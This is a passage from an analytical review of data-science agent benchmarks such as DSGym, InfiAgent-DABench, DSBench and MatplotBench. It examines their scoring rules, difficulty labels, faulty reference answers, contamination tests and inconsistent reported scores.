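For most Kaggle measures, however, Dong and colleagues recommend a linear score, because these measures have no natural zero. Suppose the baseline accuracy is 0.80, the reference is 0.95 and an agent reaches 0.90. The log-ratio score is 0.69 when calculated from accuracy and 0.50 when calculated from the error rate, though both describe the same predictions. The linear score is 0.67 either way. The recommended score has a floor of 0 and an upper limit of 3, so it is essentially RPG with an upper limit added.

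The re-scoring of MLE-bench gives a reason for caution about graded scores. Its graded score was set to 0 at the median human submission and 1 at the gold medal threshold. Medals divided the top ten agents into four tiers, while the graded score divided them into only three and separated the leaders less clearly. Only 10.8% of runs had beaten the gold threshold, so the graded score added little information above it, and a few extreme values on Kaggle's measures added noise. The case for graded scores is strongest where many agents already pass the threshold. DSBench was not among the re-scored benchmarks, and its RPG scale begins and ends at different points, so RPG may separate agents better or worse than the graded score did on MLE-bench.

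### Valid files, few medals

DSPredict, a newer set of Kaggle tasks, addresses the mismatch between test sets by having Kaggle grade the submissions, so agents and people are scored on the same test data. The benchmark therefore depends on Kaggle continuing to accept submissions. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 276 competitions that had closed after 2017 but still accepted submissions. It kept those that took CSV files, had less than 15 GB of data and a working leaderboard, and called for real modelling work.

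The team sorted the remaining competitions into 38 easy and 54 hard ones. The easy set is mostly Kaggle's practice competitions. The hard set includes predicting molecular properties, finding salt deposits in seismic images and forecasting visits to Wikipedia pages. However, it also includes a few introductory exercises, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

On the hard tasks, nine of the 12 model configurations produced valid files more than 60% of the time, but none won medals on more than 4.8% of the tasks. The table shows some of the results.

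| Model | Valid file | Better than the median entrant | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 85.7% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 69.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 52.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The percentages reported for valid files and medals are consistent with a total of 42 competitions, not 54. For example, GPT-5.1's medal rate of 4.8% equals two medals out of 42. Twelve of the hard competitions therefore seem to be missing from the results, and *DSGym* does not explain why.

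These models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. They also worked in a simple scaffold, with limits of ten hours per task and two hours per code execution, according to Together AI's research summary, *DSGym* (2026). Under the same scaffold, GPT-5.1 won medals on 22.73% of MLE-bench Lite tasks, so it did much better there than on DSPredict's hard tasks. One likely reason is that the DSPredict tasks are more difficult. Another possible reason is that Nie and colleagues chose newer competitions, whose solutions models were less likely to have seen in training. These results cannot separate the two effects.

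Nie and colleagues attribute much of the gap between valid files and good ones to a "simplicity bias". When an agent runs into technical problems, it often falls back on a simple method and stops once it has a valid file, without checking whether a better result is possible.

In one task, agents had to estimate the position and angle of every car in photographs of streets. GPT-5.1 tried to analyze the images with OpenCV, a common image-analysis library, but it was not installed. The model then checked whether two simple properties of the accompanying image masks could predict the number of cars, and neither could. It finally predicted 11 identical cars for every photograph, each with the median position and angle from the training data. The file was valid and beat 4.57% of the entrants. DSBench's task success rate would count a file like this as a full success.

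In the Wikipedia traffic task, GPT-5.1 had to forecast daily visits to about 145,000 pages. It held back 62 days of data and used them to compare several simple forecasts, including the last known value, the average of the past 30 days and a weekly pattern. The median of the past 30 days had the lowest error, so the agent used that and beat 51.33% of the entrants. Nie and colleagues classify this run under "low-effort heuristics", although the agent had tested its choice against other forecasts. The stronger criticism is that it never compared the median with a trained model.

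The sandbox also contributed to the poor results. In the team's analysis of the hard tasks, 37 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs had problems such as time limits or libraries it was not allowed to install. A person on Kaggle could have installed the library or let the model train overnight. Some of the apparent lack of persistence may therefore be a reasonable response to these limits.

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from none to high improved its results. Its share of valid files on the hard tasks increased from 69.0% to 85.7%, and its average percentile on the easy tasks rose from 45.7 to 60.4. Nearly all its files on the easy tasks were valid at both settings, so the higher percentile there must come mainly from better predictions. This suggests that at least part of the simplicity bias comes from the model rather than the sandbox.

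## How task difficulty is labelled and what the labels predict

A difficulty label is useful if agents fail more often on the tasks marked hard. Benchmark builders can base labels on a person's or model's rating of each task, on a feature such as the number of steps it requires, or on how often agents have failed at it. InfiAgent-DABench uses GPT-4's ratings. MatplotBench has no labels, and DSBench looks for patterns of difficulty in its own results.

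### How GPT-4 ranked the questions in InfiAgent-DABench

Hu and colleagues drew 80 random groups of five questions. GPT-4 ranked the questions in each group by difficulty 100 times, considering how complex the data processing was, how much subject knowledge it required and how sophisticated the code had to be. In each ranking, the hardest question earned 5 points and the easiest 0, and the team averaged each question's points. They divided the scale into thirds, at 1.667 and 3.335, which gave 82 easy, 87 medium and 88 hard questions.

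This description does not fully explain the labels. If the team drew each of the 80 groups of five independently and at random from the 257 public questions, the chance that a given question appeared in no group is (1 − 5/257)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.21, so about 53 questions should have no score. Yet all 257 have a label. The team may have arranged the groups so that every question appeared, or ranked more than 80 groups.

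If every question appeared at least once, the 400 places left room for only 143 repeat appearances, so at least 114 questions appeared in just one group. Such a question's label depends heavily on the other four in its group. Suppose a question is exactly in the middle of the difficulty order and GPT-4 ranks every group correctly. Each of the other four questions is equally likely to be easier or harder, so the middle question has only a 6/16 (37.5%) chance of coming third. If the points are evenly spaced (0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5), it has a 31% chance of being labelled easy and the same chance of being labelled hard.

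Ranking each group 100 times does not solve this, because the group stays the same. The repetitions measure how consistent GPT-4 is, and averaging them does not remove an error it makes every time, such as overestimating a question's difficulty. If the team had spread its 8,000 rankings over 8,000 different groups, each question would have appeared in about 156 of them.

### What the labels follow

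The labels closely follow the number of data-analysis concepts in a question.

| Concepts in the question | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 77 | 59 | 14 | 150 |
| Two | 4 | 28 | 65 | 97 |
| Three or four | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Guessing "easy" for tasks with one concept and "hard" for tasks with more would get 151 of the 257 labels right (59%), compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

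The prompts for writing the questions had already set the number of concepts. For each file, the team asked GPT-4 for three simple questions with one concept, three complex ones with one or more, and three more complex ones with several. GPT-4 later tended to rank as hard the questions it had written when asked for hard ones, so the agreement between the prompt and the ranking is not independent evidence of difficulty. The labels may still be right, since a question with more operations offers more chances for a mistake.

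All 19 machine-learning questions are in the hard group, although such questions can be quite mechanical. The Titanic question on predicting survival, for example, takes only a few lines of standard code. GPT-4's labels may reflect how advanced the topic sounds rather than how likely an agent is to get the answer wrong.

The team could have tested the difficulty labels in two ways. Its experts had already compared the difficulty of human-written and GPT-4-generated questions in pairs, and they could have compared questions with different labels in the same way. The team could also have broken down the results of 34 models by difficulty level, which the paper does not do.

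### Whether agents fail more often on the higher levels

A later experiment by You and colleagues gives a partial answer. To find out which parts of their scaffold mattered, they ran GPT-4o mini on only the 175 medium and hard questions, where it scored 77.14% (135 correct). The same model and scaffold scored 82.88% on the full set (213 of 257). If both scores come from the same run, the agent got 78 of the 82 easy questions right, so it failed on about 5% of the easy questions and 23% of the others, a difference too large to be chance.

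Some of this gap comes from the all-or-nothing scoring rule. The partial scores that You and colleagues report are all consistent with 355 subquestions in the 175 medium and hard questions, or about two each. That leaves 106 of the benchmark's 461 subquestions for the 82 easy questions, or 1.3 each. With partial credit for each question, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 11 but doesn't close, which suggests that the individual subquestions are harder too.

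The number of subquestions could thus itself serve as a simple difficulty label. *TaskWeaver* (2023), which introduces another scaffold, groups its InfiAgent-DABench results by this number. Anyone can check the count, unlike GPT-4's ranking.

You et al. combined medium and hard questions, so their results can't show whether hard questions are harder than medium ones. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, and it is unknown whether the order of the three levels holds for current models. This would be difficult to find out with this benchmark, because an agent that scores 95% gets only about 13 questions wrong, and some of those may have faulty reference answers. If the agent missed 3 easy, 4 medium and 6 hard questions, the order would look right but could easily be due to chance.

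Any such comparison should also hide the labels from the agent. The prompts printed in *Data Interpreter* (2024), a paper on another data-science agent, include the level, for example "the difficulty level is easy". An agent that reads this might plan or check less. The effect could go in either direction, and it would make a breakdown by level hard to interpret.

### Whether the gallery can stand in for a label in MatplotBench

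Yang and colleagues wanted MatplotBench to balance easy and challenging plots but did not label individual tasks by difficulty. They describe three example plots as increasingly difficult, and none of the three models they show drew the hardest one correctly.

The source gallery is an unreliable substitute for a difficulty label. The team went to OriginLab's gallery for "more advanced" examples, but they chose plots that were attractive or complex, and an attractive plot can be easy to draw. The Matplotlib examples also include 3D plots and other demanding types.

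The galleries also differ in ways unrelated to how hard a plot is to draw. Only the OriginLab tasks have reference figures from another program, and only they keep their original data. Models have probably seen much more Matplotlib gallery code in training. A lower average on the OriginLab tasks could reflect any of these differences. The comparison would also be imprecise, with 75 tasks from one gallery and 25 from the other. If scores within each gallery had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the averages would be about 11 points.

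Models can also score higher on plotting tasks labelled hard than on those labelled easy. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the plotting part of Qwen-Agent's Code Interpreter benchmark, which has an easy and a hard set. GPT-4 scored 60.8% on the easy set and 66.7% on the hard one. With the MatPlotAgent scaffold, it scored 68.4% and 72.6%.

### Difficulty inferred from results in DSBench

For the data-analysis questions, *DSBench* breaks down the accuracy of GPT-4o in AutoGen by contest year.

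| Contest year | Questions answered correctly | Change from the previous year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 66.67% | – |
| 2013 | 61.97% | −4.7 |
| 2014 | 17.78% | −44.2 |
| 2015 | 17.86% | +0.1 |
| 2016 | 14.29% | −3.6 |
| 2017 | 13.01% | −1.3 |

Accuracy in DSBench fell by 44 points between the 2013 and 2014 contest questions and by only about five points over the next three years. The table's caption mentions "little difference" between most periods, which does not fit this pattern well. DSBench concludes that the contest became harder over the years as analysts gained better tools, but gradual progress in technology would not produce such a sudden drop. A change in the contest's format or in the length of its cases is a more likely cause, and models may also have seen more of the older questions in training. Different numbers of answer options cannot explain the whole drop, because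 guessing would account for at most 25 points even if the early questions had all had four options and the later ones had all been fill-in questions.

About 155 to 200 of the 466 questions must come from 2012 and 2013 for these rates to average 34.12%. Those questions would account for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the agent's correct answers. An agent's overall score in 2024 therefore combined fairly good results on the early contests with very poor ones on the rest.

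Accuracy also fell as the total input became longer, and the team saw a similar trend with other models. If the later cases were longer, length and year may reflect the same effect. Separating them would require comparing long and short cases from the same year, but with only 38 challenges over six years there are few to compare. Prompt length probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because AutoGen received the location of the data files and could open them with code, so a large workbook did not have to fill its prompt. Longer cases probably also have more rules and tables to combine.

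For the modelling tasks, the team found no clear trend with input length. One reason may be that the task descriptions vary less in length, from 216 to 2,505 words. The team also measured a different outcome, the task success rate, which ignores the quality of the predictions. A longer description might lead to worse predictions without preventing the agent from producing a valid file.

The breakdown of the modelling tasks by period contains an error. It gives success rates of 50.00% before 2019, 53.33% for 2019 and 2020, 25.00% for 2021 and 2022, and 51.61% from 2023. The paper attributes these rates to GPT-4o in AutoGen, whose overall rate is 71.62%. The overall rate can't be higher than the rate for every period, so the period rates and the overall rate can't both be right for the same run.

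The table may show results from a different scaffold, possibly Code Interpreter. If the periods cover all 74 competitions, 53.33% has to be 8 of 15 and 51.61% has to be 16 of 31. The other 28 competitions could then be split into 4 successes out of 8 and 5 out of 20, for a total of 33 out of 74. That is 44.59%, the rate reported for GPT-4o in Code Interpreter. Other splits are possible, so this is only a plausible guess. In any case, the table is poor evidence about whether newer competitions are harder.

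*DSBench* also understates how much models agree on which questions are hard. It claims "minimal overlap" between the questions that different models solve, and gives the example of Llama3-8b and GPT-3.5, which it says solved 61 and 79 questions. But the accuracies in its main results correspond to 79 solved questions for Llama3-8b and 95 for GPT-3.5. The paper reports an overlap of 64.21%, which equals 61/95, so 61 seems to be the number of questions that both models solved.

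On this reading, GPT-3.5 solved 77% of the questions that Llama3-8b solved and only 9% of those it failed. If the two models' successes had been unrelated, both would have solved only about 16 of the same questions (79 × 95 / 466). One weak model's results therefore predicted the other's well. Some of the agreement could come from a shared preference for certain answer letters, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 77% and 9%.

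### Opinions, steps and pass rates on other benchmarks

In other benchmarks, difficulty labels based on human judgment can predict scores, but not always. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system for analyzing public data, labelled its questions easy, medium or hard by how complex they seemed. All five models did at least as well on medium questions as on easy ones. Four did worst on the hard questions, but GPT OSS 120B scored 8.1, 8.2 and 8.2 on the three levels. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 business tasks, also used labels assigned by its authors, and hid them from the agents and the grader. Scores fell from easy to hard for all 16 systems, including several from 2026, by between 5.37 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 27.39 points (GPT-4.1 Nano).

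Difficulty labels depend less on opinion when they are based on step counts. *AIDABench* (2026), another data-analysis benchmark, sets its levels by the number of key operations an expert would perform: up to six, seven to 12, or at least 13. All 11 models did worse at each higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 84.34%, 71.31% and 50.54% with three attempts per task. Step counts predicted scores slightly less reliably in *MedAgentBench* (2025), which tests agents on medical records. Ten of its 12 models did no better as the number of steps increased, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.83% on two-step tasks and 63.33% on longer ones.

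A step count can also fail to show why a task is hard. The older model o4-mini scored 76.39% on the easy tasks in *DABstep* and 14.55% on the hard ones. *DABstep* attributes the drop to reasoning over several steps. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the documentation, because an agent that writes good database queries without applying the written business rules gets "a clean, wrong number". Both explanations can be true, since the agent has to find the rules and then apply them in order. But 294 of the 332 hard tasks concern payment fees, so a low score on them may reflect difficulty with one company's fee rules more than difficulty with multi-step analysis in general.

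Several features together may predict failure better than a step count. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicted how agents would do on software problems from features that a program can calculate. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the outcomes occurred. The study recommends reporting scores by difficulty quartile to show whether an agent has improved on hard tasks or only on easy ones.

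The most direct way to label difficulty is to measure pass rates. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) ran the model QwQ-32B 16 times on each of 3,675 medical questions and sorted the questions into five levels by how often it was right. All the models tested scored lower as the level rose. QwQ-32B's success did not correlate meaningfully with the number of links in the chain of medical facts behind a question.

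Estimating a task's pass rate accurately requires many runs. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the rate measured over 16 runs has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and a single run can give only 0% or 100%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used up to 32 runs per problem on small sets of mathematics problems, but only one run on each of its four agent benchmarks. One run of GPT-4o in AutoGen on the data-analysis part of DSBench cost $114 in 2024, so 16 runs would have cost about $1,800.

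Difficulty can also be labelled by how long a task takes a person, which does not depend on any model. MLE-bench bases its levels on how long an experienced engineer would need, but DSBench gives only an average of 18.5 minutes per question. At that rate, one person would need about 144 hours to answer all 466 questions, and several people would have to do so to average out differences in skill. The times might still be poor predictors of difficulty for agents, because a person who doesn't know the right Excel formula could spend a long time counting the voters of Delta, while an agent can do it in one line of code.

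Pass rates capture such differences, but they also make faulty tasks look difficult. A question with a wrong reference answer would have a pass rate near zero and so rank among the hardest in the benchmark.

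## Checks of the benchmarks: missing data files, wrong answers and memorised tasks

Wrong reference answers make an agent look worse than it is, while shortcuts make it look better by letting it answer correctly without the data it is meant to analyse. Nie and colleagues looked for both faults in January 2026, when they adapted older benchmarks for *DSGym*. They examined DAEval, the question set of InfiAgent-DABench, but not DSBench or MatplotBench.

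### Answering without the data files

The team gave models questions from the benchmarks DAEval, QRData and DiscoveryBench but withheld the data files. QRData tests statistical and causal reasoning, and DiscoveryBench requires models to state findings that a dataset supports. If a question requires its data file, a model without the file should almost never answer correctly.

Without the data, accuracy dropped by 86.8% on DAEval, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. These are best read as relative drops, (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the accuracy with the data and *b* the accuracy without it. A drop of 86.8 percentage points would take even a model that scored 90% down to 3.2%, which does not fit the team's statement that models kept "substantial accuracy" on all three benchmarks. The last column of the table applies the drops to a hypothetical agent that scores 80% on each benchmark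 with the data.

| Benchmark | Relative drop | Share of accuracy kept | Score without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAEval | 86.8% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| DiscoveryBench | 44.4% | 55.6% | 44.5% |
| QRData | 40.5% | 59.5% | 47.6% |

The agent would still answer about 27 of DAEval's 257 public questions correctly. DAEval's result is far better than the other two, although *DSGym* presents all three as signs of the same problem.

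Most of the difference probably comes from the form of the answers. One DAEval question asks for the mean closing price of a share, and a model would not guess the answer, 570.68, without the file. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, and DiscoveryBench draws on published research, so a model may already know the finding. Some DAEval questions can also be guessed. One asks whether the body-mass values in an insurance file are normally distributed and allows two answers. Another asks for the number of outliers in a column, and the answer is 0. But many questions also require a coefficient or a p-value, and under the all-or-nothing rule a model that guesses the word correctly still fails if the number is wrong.

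The experiment could understate the number of shortcuts, because a careful model may decline to answer when the file is missing. The DiscoveryBench figure is also weakened by doubts about the benchmark's reference answers. *DataSTORM* (2026), which describes a system for exploring databases, inspected ten of them, could not verify the calculations behind them, and judged many to be wrong.

### DAEval-Verified

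Nie and colleagues then filtered the benchmarks in two steps. They first reviewed every item by hand, removing those that were ambiguous, impossible to score or inconsistent with their reference answers, and correcting smaller faults such as typing errors and mismatched rounding rules. Next, they gave the remaining questions to five leading models without the data files and removed every question that at least three of the models got right.

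The cleaned set, DAEval-Verified, has 181 questions, judging by the scores on it. GPT-4o's score of 92.26%, for example, corresponds to 167 correct answers out of 181. With 181 questions in this set, *DSGym*'s four data-analysis sets also add up to the reported total of 972. The two filters therefore removed 76 of the 257 public questions, or 30%.

The no-data result limits how many of the 76 questions could have been removed as shortcuts. A model that scored 90% with the data would get about 30 questions right without it, so five such models would give about 150 correct answers. The second filter needs three correct answers to remove a question, so it could have removed at most about 50. If the same five models took part in both steps, the manual review must have removed at least 26 questions that Hu and colleagues' experts had approved, or one in ten of the benchmark's questions.

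One removed question asks whether vaccination rates differ significantly between countries that use different vaccines. It requires a yes or no and a p-value, but the stored reference answer contains only "no". If a grader checked only the stored values, an agent could guess yes or no and have an even chance of passing without running the test. One faulty multiple-choice question in QRData gives "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain" as both option A and option B.

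Some other reference answers are open to dispute. In one DAEval question, the agent has to delete all passengers without a cabin number and replace missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". Qwen3-Coder used the median of the full list, 28.0, but the reference answer is 36.0, the median after the deletion. Nie and colleagues count the model's answer as a failure to follow instructions, but the words "all passengers" support its interpretation at least as well.

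Another question asks which variable correlates most strongly with countries' happiness scores. The reference answer is the happiness rank, since the constraints require comparing all other numerical variables with the score. Claude Sonnet 4 left out the rank because it is derived from the score, and answered GDP per person. This broke the constraints but would have been more useful to an analyst.

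Such disputable answers matter more as scores approach the maximum. Apart from two small models, the models that the team tested without further training scored between 82.32% and 92.82% on DAEval-Verified. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 92.26%, while the much newer GPT-5.1 scored 89.50% at high reasoning effort. The gap is only five questions, so a few disputable answers could reverse it. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

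### A correct guess need not be a memory

*DSGym* lists several possible causes of shortcuts, including contamination, pattern matching and knowledge of the subject. In their summary for Together AI, Nie and colleagues attribute the shortcuts more firmly to "information memorized during training". The experiment does not establish this, because any of the listed causes could produce a right answer without the data file.

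Two QRData questions show the difference. One asks whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical. The model answered "categorical", which anyone could infer from the name. The other asks which group of migraine patients was more often free of pain 24 hours after acupuncture. The model looked for data files in the folder and found none. It then wrote from memory that 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group were free of pain. It calculated rates of 23.26% and 4.35% from these figures and chose the treatment group.

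Those four numbers are hard to explain unless the model remembered them. But the study is a well-known textbook example, so the model may have learned it without seeing QRData. A model that knew nothing about the study would also have had at least a 50% chance of choosing the right group.

Neither question tests whether an agent can use a file, so the source of the answer makes no difference to the validity of the score. It does affect the remedy, because new numbers in the migraine file could stop a model from answering from memory, but no change to the values would stop it from inferring what "smoke" means.

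The second filter also removes some sound questions by chance. If five models guess independently on a question with two options, at least three will be right 50% of the time, compared with about 10% for a question with four options. Real models share many expectations, so their guesses tend to agree. The filter will usually remove a question about a treatment that worked and keep a similar one about a treatment that failed. The cleaned set forces agents to read the data, but surprising results are probably more common in it than in ordinary work.

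Accuracy on QRData fell for every model after this filter, by up to about 21% in relative terms. Part of that fall occurs because removing questions a model answers correctly lowers its score, whatever made those questions easy. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and a filter removes 20 of those 60, its score falls from 60% to 50% (40 out of 80).

### Error rates in related benchmarks

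BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into queries in the database language SQL, has the best-studied reference answers in this area. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random BIRD items by hand and found faults in 68 (34%, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 41%). BIRD's team had released a corrected version in November 2025, after a review by five doctoral students and industry engineers, but it still contained 47 of the 68 faults.

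Reported error rates depend heavily on what auditors count as an error. *SALUS* cites one earlier audit that found 106 errors in BIRD's development set (6.91%) and another that found 768 (50.1%). The percentages imply that both audits covered about 1,534 questions, so sample size cannot explain the gap. For example, auditors can classify an ambiguous question as either an error or a difficult question, depending on their definition.

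*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) used software to flag possible errors, which SQL experts then confirmed or rejected. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found errors in 52.8% of a smaller version of BIRD and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, another SQL benchmark. It also corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 agents, some of which moved by up to nine places in the ranking.

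Other benchmarks have much lower rates of problems. Reviewers checked 275 items in *ConDABench* (2025), a set of data-analysis tasks built from articles and notebooks, and found that 92.73% needed no correction. *ELT-Bench-Verified* removed only 30 of 2,494 columns (1.2%) because of suspect reference answers.

*DSAEval* (2026) used GPT-5 and Grok-4 to draft questions and answers from notebooks and textbooks, then kept 641 candidates and rejected 1,780 (73.5%). The selection also aimed for a varied set of tasks, so many of the rejected candidates may have had no errors. The rejections took place before publication, whereas the BIRD audits examined a finished benchmark, so the 73.5% is not comparable with the audits' findings. The closest figure for DAEval is the 15% of items that Hu and colleagues' experts rejected.

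*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing model judges, also used only part of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark of 500 tasks. It included only the two categories that looked most reliable on inspection, which left 50 tasks. This is a reason to check DA-Code, but it does not mean the other 450 tasks are faulty.

### What these rates imply for the three suites

These percentages cannot be applied to DAEval, DSBench or MatplotBench. For example, a BIRD query may have to join several tables, while a DAEval question uses one file and usually specifies the method.

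High scores are also evidence that most reference answers are correct. An agent that never reproduces a wrong reference answer can score no higher than the share of reference answers that are correct. OpenAI's agent scored about 90% on DSBench's data-analysis questions. If 34% of the reference answers were wrong, as *SALUS* found in BIRD, the agent would have had to match wrong answers on at least 24% of the questions. A lenient judge, memorized answers or shared mistakes could produce some matches, but probably not that many. DSBench's error rate is therefore likely to be well below 34%.

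Individual faults are still easy to find. One DAEval question asks which country in the "Americas" region has the highest average number of cases of a disease, and the reference answer is Congo. That answer is wrong unless the data file lists Congo under the wrong region. Another asks for outliers "using the Z-score method", but its constraints require the box-plot rule.

In DSBench's best-known example, the count of voters in Delta, the reference answer is 121 (option I), but the paper's overview diagram shows an agent finishing with 115 (option C). The diagram may be only an illustration. Counting the rows in the workbook would give the correct number.

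There seems to be no published independent audit of DSBench's reference answers or MatplotBench's reference figures. *ELT-Bench-Verified* offers a good method for auditing DSBench. In that audit, three data engineers wrote new queries for all 30 suspect columns without seeing the stored answers or the proposed corrections. They often disagreed, so the auditors dropped the columns instead of choosing new answers.

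For DSBench, two experienced financial modellers could independently solve 100 random questions, and a third could examine the disagreements. At the 18.5 minutes per question that people took in DSBench's own test, solving them would take the two modellers about 62 hours between them. If the true error rate were 10%, the estimate would have a margin of about six percentage points either way. The modellers would need to be more accurate than the people in that test, who scored 64.06%. When solvers are wrong that often, it is hard to tell from a disagreement whether the solver or the reference answer is wrong.

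Software could narrow the search for wrong reference answers. *SALUS* has models from different companies answer the same question and looks for cases where they agree with each other but not with the reference answer. If four models are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that all four are wrong and agree is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. Real models share some misreadings, so *SALUS* also learns which models to trust on which kinds of query. On 298 hand-checked BIRD tasks, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for a simple majority vote.

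An audit of MatplotBench could start with the 75 figures that Yang and colleagues drew with their own code, using a program to compare the values in that code with the data in the requests. The 25 OriginLab figures exist only as images, so people would have to redraw them from the requests and look for differences from the originals that the requests do not explain.

### Testing for contamination

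Much of the material in the three suites is public. Hu and colleagues released the evaluation data for InfiAgent-DABench on GitHub, and InfiAgent had posted a copy on Hugging Face by April 2024. A model trained on later web data may have seen both questions and answers. ModelOff's past questions, possibly with solutions, and many Kaggle notebooks are also online. Public access makes contamination possible but does not show how much it raises scores. The no-data experiment on DAEval seems to be the only direct test for contamination on these suites.

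The best test for memorisation of DAEval would use the 346 questions that Hu and colleagues kept private. A model that has memorised the public answers should do worse on the private questions. With accuracies around 90%, the comparison could detect a gap of about five points or more. The private questions might be harder, so the test should include an older model whose training ended before the public questions were released. If only the newer model showed a gap, contamination would be the likely cause.

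An easier test is to ask the questions without the data file and look for answers specific to the benchmark. The mean fare in DAEval's Titanic file is 34.65, while in the widely copied list of 891 passengers it is 32.20. A model that answers 32.20 has memorised the Titanic data, while one that answers 34.65 was probably trained on DAEval or the same file. Repeating a wrong reference answer is stronger evidence of memorisation. For example, a model that names Congo as the worst-affected country in the Americas is unlikely to have worked that out from data.

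Researchers can also test whether a model remembers the wording of a task. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking chip designs, masked two passages in each of 60 task descriptions and asked four models to restore them, which gave 480 responses. It interprets the low recovery rate as a sign of low contamination risk. The test counts only exact matches, so it would miss a model that remembers the answer but not the wording. In DAEval it could also give false alarms, because many constraints use stock phrases such as "rounded to two decimal places". Running the test on the private questions would show how often a model can guess such phrases.

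A tester could check for memorized answers to the ModelOff questions by changing the numbers, as Lai and colleagues did with programming exercises. In the power-plant case, the cap price is $82.02 if it rises by 2% a year and $88.67 if it rises by 3%. A model that still answers $82.02 when the rate is changed to 3% has either recalled the original answer or misread the question. Shuffling the options in the 325 multiple-choice questions would reveal a model that has memorized only the letters.

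Agents with web access can find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this leakage. For a ModelOff question, a search might return a link that names the benchmark, a page with the original contest case, or a page with the answer. Evaluators can detect all three if they log the search results and the pages an agent opens. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by turning off web search in all their evaluations.

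An agent that recalls the outcomes of test rows in a Kaggle task is cheating. Recalling from a notebook which method worked well is closer to expertise, but it still gives the agent an advantage it would not have on a company's private data. A tester could measure this advantage by renaming the columns, rescaling the values and rewriting the description so that the model no longer recognises the competition, then recording how far the score drops. Part of that drop could occur without any memorisation, because meaningful column names also help an analyst who has never seen the data. The tester would have to disguise some brand-new competitions in the same way and subtract the drop on those from the drop on the original tasks.

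MatplotBench's 25 OriginLab tasks kept their original data, so a tester could change a few values in each data file and check whether the agent plots the new values or reproduces the gallery image. The vision model that scores MatplotBench might not detect such small changes, so a program should read the plotted values from the agent's code.

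## Scores reported by different teams on the same tasks

The original InfiAgent-DABench results include GPT-4 on the same questions in three scaffolds. GPT-4 scored 78.99% in the simple ReAct scaffold that Hu and colleagues built for the benchmark, 71.48% in AutoGen and 47.52% in XAgent, a general-purpose scaffold for complex tasks. Based on its XAgent score alone, GPT-4 would rank below GPT-3.5, which scored 60.70% in the ReAct scaffold.

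The team's scaffold also beat Qwen-Agent when both ran Qwen-72B-Chat (59.92% against 55.25%), so it won all three comparisons with ready-made scaffolds. This may be because a short loop suits short questions. But developers also know their own scaffold best and notice when it breaks, while they usually run a rival's scaffold unmodified. Scores that a team publishes for other people's agents may therefore be lower than the developers of those agents would get.

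XAgent's score of 47.52% also doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 257. The largest subset that would give this score is 242 questions, with 115 correct. If XAgent failed to finish the other 15 questions and the team left them out, its score on the full set would be 44.7%.

### How much of a difference can be chance

Every score has a sampling error, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*.

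- For 80% on the 257 questions of InfiAgent-DABench, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 257) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.
- For 90% on the 466 data-analysis questions of DSBench, it is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 466) ≈ 2.7 points.

The real margins are wider because questions about the same challenge or file are not independent. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With about 12 questions per challenge, a ρ of 0.1 raises the margin from 2.7 to 4.0 points, and a ρ of 0.3 raises it to 5.7. InfiAgent-DABench has about five questions for each of its 52 files, so a ρ of 0.1 would raise its margin from 4.9 to 5.8 points.

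XAgent's 31-point deficit is far too large to be chance. AutoGen's 7.5-point deficit is about equal to the 7.4-point margin of error for a difference between two independent scores.

A comparison can be more precise when two agents answer the same questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. With GPT-4o, You et al. report 221 correct answers for their scaffold, DatawiseAgent, and 209 for ReAct. If the two scaffolds disagreed on 30 questions, the split was 21 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 60, the split was 36 to 24, which is much weaker evidence because the probability rises to about 15%. The published totals are compatible with both cases, so teams should also release their results for each question.

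### Data Interpreter: 94.93% or 75.78%

The largest disagreement over InfiAgent-DABench scores concerns Data Interpreter, an agent that breaks a request into a graph of smaller tasks and revises the graph when one of them fails. *Data Interpreter* reports a score of 94.93% with GPT-4o, but You et al. ran the same agent and model and got 75.78%. The difference is about 49 questions, which sampling error cannot explain.

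The two papers even disagree about whether the agent helps.

| | *Data Interpreter* | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, baseline | 75.92% | 81.32% |
| GPT-4o in Data Interpreter | 94.93% | 75.78% |
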